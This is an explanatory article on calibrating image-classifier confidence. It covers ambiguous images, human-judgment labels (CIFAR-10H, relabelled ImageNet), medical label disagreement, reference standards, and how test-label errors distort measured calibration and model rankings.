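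This holds for ensembles, recalibration and any other way of computing the confidence. A detector of unfamiliar images would not distinguish between the hospitals either. A prediction set that contains only "malignant" would have 90% coverage at one hospital and 60% at the other. Adding "benign" restores the coverage at both, but the doctor then learns nothing from the set because it contains both possible diagnoses.

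Any guarantee about a classifier's confidence on new images therefore requires either an assumption about what has stayed the same or some labels from the new setting. Reweighting assumes that scans that look the same carry the same risk, which is false for at least one of these two hospitals. About 250 labelled scans that the classifier called "malignant" would be enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 60%, and the hospital could also use them to fit a new temperature. It would need to check again whenever its scanner or patients changed.

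## What is the right confidence for an ambiguous image?

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of an animal, and six call it a wolf and four call it a husky. Most test sets keep only the majority answer, "wolf". A classifier that reports 0.6 for "wolf" on many such photographs is right every time, so it looks underconfident by 40 points. If each test label were instead one randomly chosen person's answer, the same classifier would be right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated. A classifier that reports 1.0 would be calibrated in the first test and overconfident by 40 points in the second. Part of the dispute over calibration is therefore about how to label ambiguous images.

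### Collecting many judgments per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. Each online worker sorted 200 images into the ten classes without a time limit. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people disagree about some of them. Most of the images are still clear, however. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these judgments to score how uncertain each image's label is, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1.

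Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used image models to propose labels for the 50,000 validation photographs. They kept the original label wherever the models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five people judged whether each proposed label applied. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the other 3,163 have none. About 29% of the images sent to raters showed several objects or belonged to classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

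In a photograph of a desk, "monitor", "desktop computer" and "computer keyboard" may all be correct, but their softmax confidences can't add up to more than one. A confidence of 0.33 in "monitor" may be a good estimate of the chance that ImageNet's single label is "monitor", but it is 67 percentage points too low if any of the three labels counts as correct. This ambiguity differs from that in the wolf photograph because nobody disagrees about what is on the desk.

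For some ambiguous images, the true answer is known. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022) uses 12,000 frames from videos of 20 kinds of event, such as weddings and protests. A single frame may not show which event it comes from, but the video does. For 1,800 of the frames, six people each rated from 0 to 100% how likely the frame was to come from a video of a given event.

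The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.67. When five of the raters repeated part of the task five months later, their new ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, so some of the disagreement between people arises because each person's own ratings vary. Sanders and colleagues suggest that people also differ in where they look, what they know and how they turn doubt into a number. For example, someone who had followed the news from Japan might recognise a frame from Princess Ayako's wedding.

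### How the choice of labels changes the results

Peterson and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned some copies on single labels and others on the full set of human judgments. The table gives each version's negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. For the human judgments, the score weights each class by its share of the votes.

| Network | Fine-tuned on | NLL, single test labels | NLL, human judgments |
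|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Single labels | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| VGG | Human judgments | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | Single labels | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet | Human judgments | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | Single labels | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| PyramidNet | Human judgments | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Each kind of fine-tuning did better on its own kind of test label. But fine-tuning on human judgments made scores at most 0.03 worse on single labels and at least 0.20 better on human judgments, so a developer who is unsure which labels matter has good reason to fine-tune on human judgments. The ranking of networks can also depend on the test labels. Before fine-tuning, a variant of ResNet did better than VGG on single labels (0.20 against 0.26, where lower is better) but worse on human judgments (0.75 against 0.71).

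More recent studies also favour training on human judgments. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on CIFAR-10H and two text datasets. The models were at least as accurate as those trained on majority labels, and the divergence between their probabilities and the vote shares was 32% lower on average. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports similar gains with about a tenth as many labels per image as earlier work.

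Recalibration depends on the labels too. Suppose a network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 on photographs that six in ten people labelled "wolf". If the held-out labels are majority votes, these photographs lower the fitted temperature, because "wolf" is always correct and a confidence of 1 would fit best. If the labels are individual judgments, the photographs move the temperature towards about 3.4, which would reduce the confidence to 0.6.

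Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10H. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) by drawing one person's answer at random for each test image and averaging over 100 draws. With a temperature fitted to majority labels, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.29%. Fitting the temperature to the human judgments instead raised it from 2.03 to 3.18 and lowered the ECE to 1.51%. One randomly chosen judgment per held-out image worked as well as all 51, so a developer doesn't need dozens of people to label every image.

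However, the average squared distance between the network's probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. The new temperature lowers confidence in general, but it does little to identify the images on which people disagree. (According to Tao and colleagues, Baan and colleagues go further and argue that ECE is ill-defined when annotators disagree, because no single correct label exists to compare with.)

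New labels have changed the ranking of models on ImageNet as well. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who saw suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label. The table gives accuracy on the images with at least one valid label, where a prediction is correct if it matches any of the image's new labels.

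| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Replacing the original labels with the new ones puts SigLIP2 ahead of DINOv3 and raises GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points, to 77.6%. If GPT-5.4's confidence averaged 77.6%, it would be overconfident by five points on the original labels but not on the new ones.

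The new labels also depend on what annotators are asked to mark. Volkov and colleagues first asked them to mark every object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they then asked for only the objects that stand out at first sight. By their count, the labels of Beyer and colleagues give more than one answer for only 14.9% of the images.

### Images on which doctors disagree

Tao and colleagues also tested classifiers on ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. The dataset lacks multiple doctors' opinions per image, so they simulated nine dermatologists. The simulated doctors agreed with the recorded diagnosis 75% of the time on average, and mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole 14% of the time. An EfficientNet had an ECE of 18.7% against these simulated opinions when its temperature was fitted to the recorded diagnoses, and 9.8% when it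 was fitted to the opinions.

Much of the first figure follows from the simulation. The simulated doctors agree with the recorded diagnosis only 75% of the time, so a classifier that always gave that diagnosis with full confidence would be overconfident by about 25 points. The simulation also makes every melanoma equally ambiguous, although some real ones are obvious. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two chest X-ray collections that would allow a better test, one with readings from three radiologists and the other with readings from five.

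Stutz and colleagues studied conformal prediction with dermatology images. When they used majority labels to set the threshold, the prediction sets contained a randomly chosen annotator's diagnosis less often than intended, by up to 10%.

### What the confidence should match

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. A confidence of 0.6 in "wolf" then means 60% of annotators would label the image "wolf". This standard is clear, and anyone who can pay for labels can test it.

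But annotators can share a mistake. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that it shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. If nine in ten people call sidewinders horned vipers, a classifier that does so with 0.9 confidence matches the annotators but is wrong every time. Asking more non-experts would only give a more precise estimate of how often they make this mistake. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels on fine-grained categories.

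The share of people who choose each label also depends on who is asked. A classifier's confidence can match the votes of the general public or those of a panel of zoologists, but not both if the two groups vote differently.

The alternative is to match a reference standard, such as a DNA test for the wolf or a biopsy for a skin lesion. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of lesion malignant, but biopsies find cancer in only 30% of such lesions. A patient who asks about her risk should hear 30%. The 60% is still useful for estimating how likely a second doctor is to disagree with the first.

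Often there is a reference standard for only some images, or for none. No test could settle whether the photograph of the desk is "really" a picture of the monitor or of the keyboard. Doctors biopsy only some lesions, and they may choose which ones using facts the photograph doesn't show, such as a patient's report that a mole has grown. Suppose 1,000 lesions look alike, doctors biopsy 200 of them, and 60 of those are malignant. If 40 of the other 800 are malignant too, the true rate is 10%, but a developer who has only the biopsy results would calibrate the classifier to 30%.

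The videos that Sanders and colleagues used provide an easy-to-obtain reference standard and allow a comparison with human judgment. On frames that people rated at most 20% likely to show the true event, a network trained on similar frames still chose the right one of four events 51% of the time. Sanders and colleagues think this is partly because the network had only four options, while the raters had to consider every kind of event. But if the network detected something that people missed, training it to match their doubts would make its confidence less accurate.

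A user may care less about whether the label is right than about whether acting on it would do harm. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to two harmless skin conditions with the same treatment, and 0.2 to melanoma. If it answers with the first condition, the chance of a wrong label is 50%, but the chance of a harmful error is 20%. A doctor may find a confidence of 0.8 more useful, while a researcher counting cases of each condition would need 0.5, because confusing the two harmless ones would make the counts wrong.

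No single number can serve both users, so the classifier should report all its class probabilities and let each user calculate the chance of the errors that matter to her. For statements about the patient or the animal, a reference standard is a better target for those probabilities than vote shares. Where no reference standard exists, vote shares are a reasonable substitute, provided the developer says whose votes they are.

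### Wrong labels and very accurate classifiers

Wrong test labels matter most when a classifier makes few errors. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 answers at 0.999 confidence and gets 10 wrong, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If 1% of the test labels are wrong and those 10 errors fall on correctly labelled images, the test counts 110 errors. The classifier then appears to be right 98.9% of the time and overconfident by one percentage point. Researchers cannot use a test set with this many wrong labels to confirm a confidence of 0.999 unless someone checks the disputed images.

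A test with 100 mislabelled images can still rank two classifiers correctly if it marks both wrong on all 100. This fails if one of them has learned to repeat the labelling mistakes. Suppose the second classifier makes 43 real errors, 33 of which match wrong labels. The test counts its other 10 errors and the 67 wrong labels it didn't repeat, for a total of 77, so it looks better than the first classifier, which is charged with at least 100.

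Something like this happens on ImageNet. According to new labels from Volkov and colleagues, 4,150 of the 48,114 images with a valid class had a wrong original label. A perfect classifier could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02 scores 91.3% on those labels, even though it is wrong on 8.6% of the images according to the new ones. Its accuracy on each group of images implies that it repeated at least 1,370 of the wrong labels, or about a third.

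Beyer and colleagues found another sign that models learn ImageNet's labelling habits. When a photograph shows a desktop computer along with a monitor and a keyboard, a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's label, "desktop computer", about 30% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time. Confidence in such an answer partly measures how well the model has learned those habits, which don't help it classify photographs from outside ImageNet.

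Label errors also affect the collections used to test distribution shift. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong. A well-calibrated network that didn't repeat these errors would look about four points overconfident there, which is as large as many of the changes in ECE that Hekler and colleagues reported for it. The estimate comes from images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 agree with each other but not with the label. It assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, which may be false if the ImageNet-V2 images are harder.

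A quicker way to clean a test set is to recheck only the images on which the classifier and the label disagree, which in the first example means 110 images instead of 10,000. But this misses every image on which the classifier and the label make the same mistake, and those images are scored as correct answers. Beyer and colleagues' procedure has this weakness for the 25,111 labels that they kept without human review because all the models agreed with them. To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, someone also has to check a random sample of the images on which the classifier and the label agree. At an error rate of one in a thousand, 3,000 such images would contain only about three mistakes.
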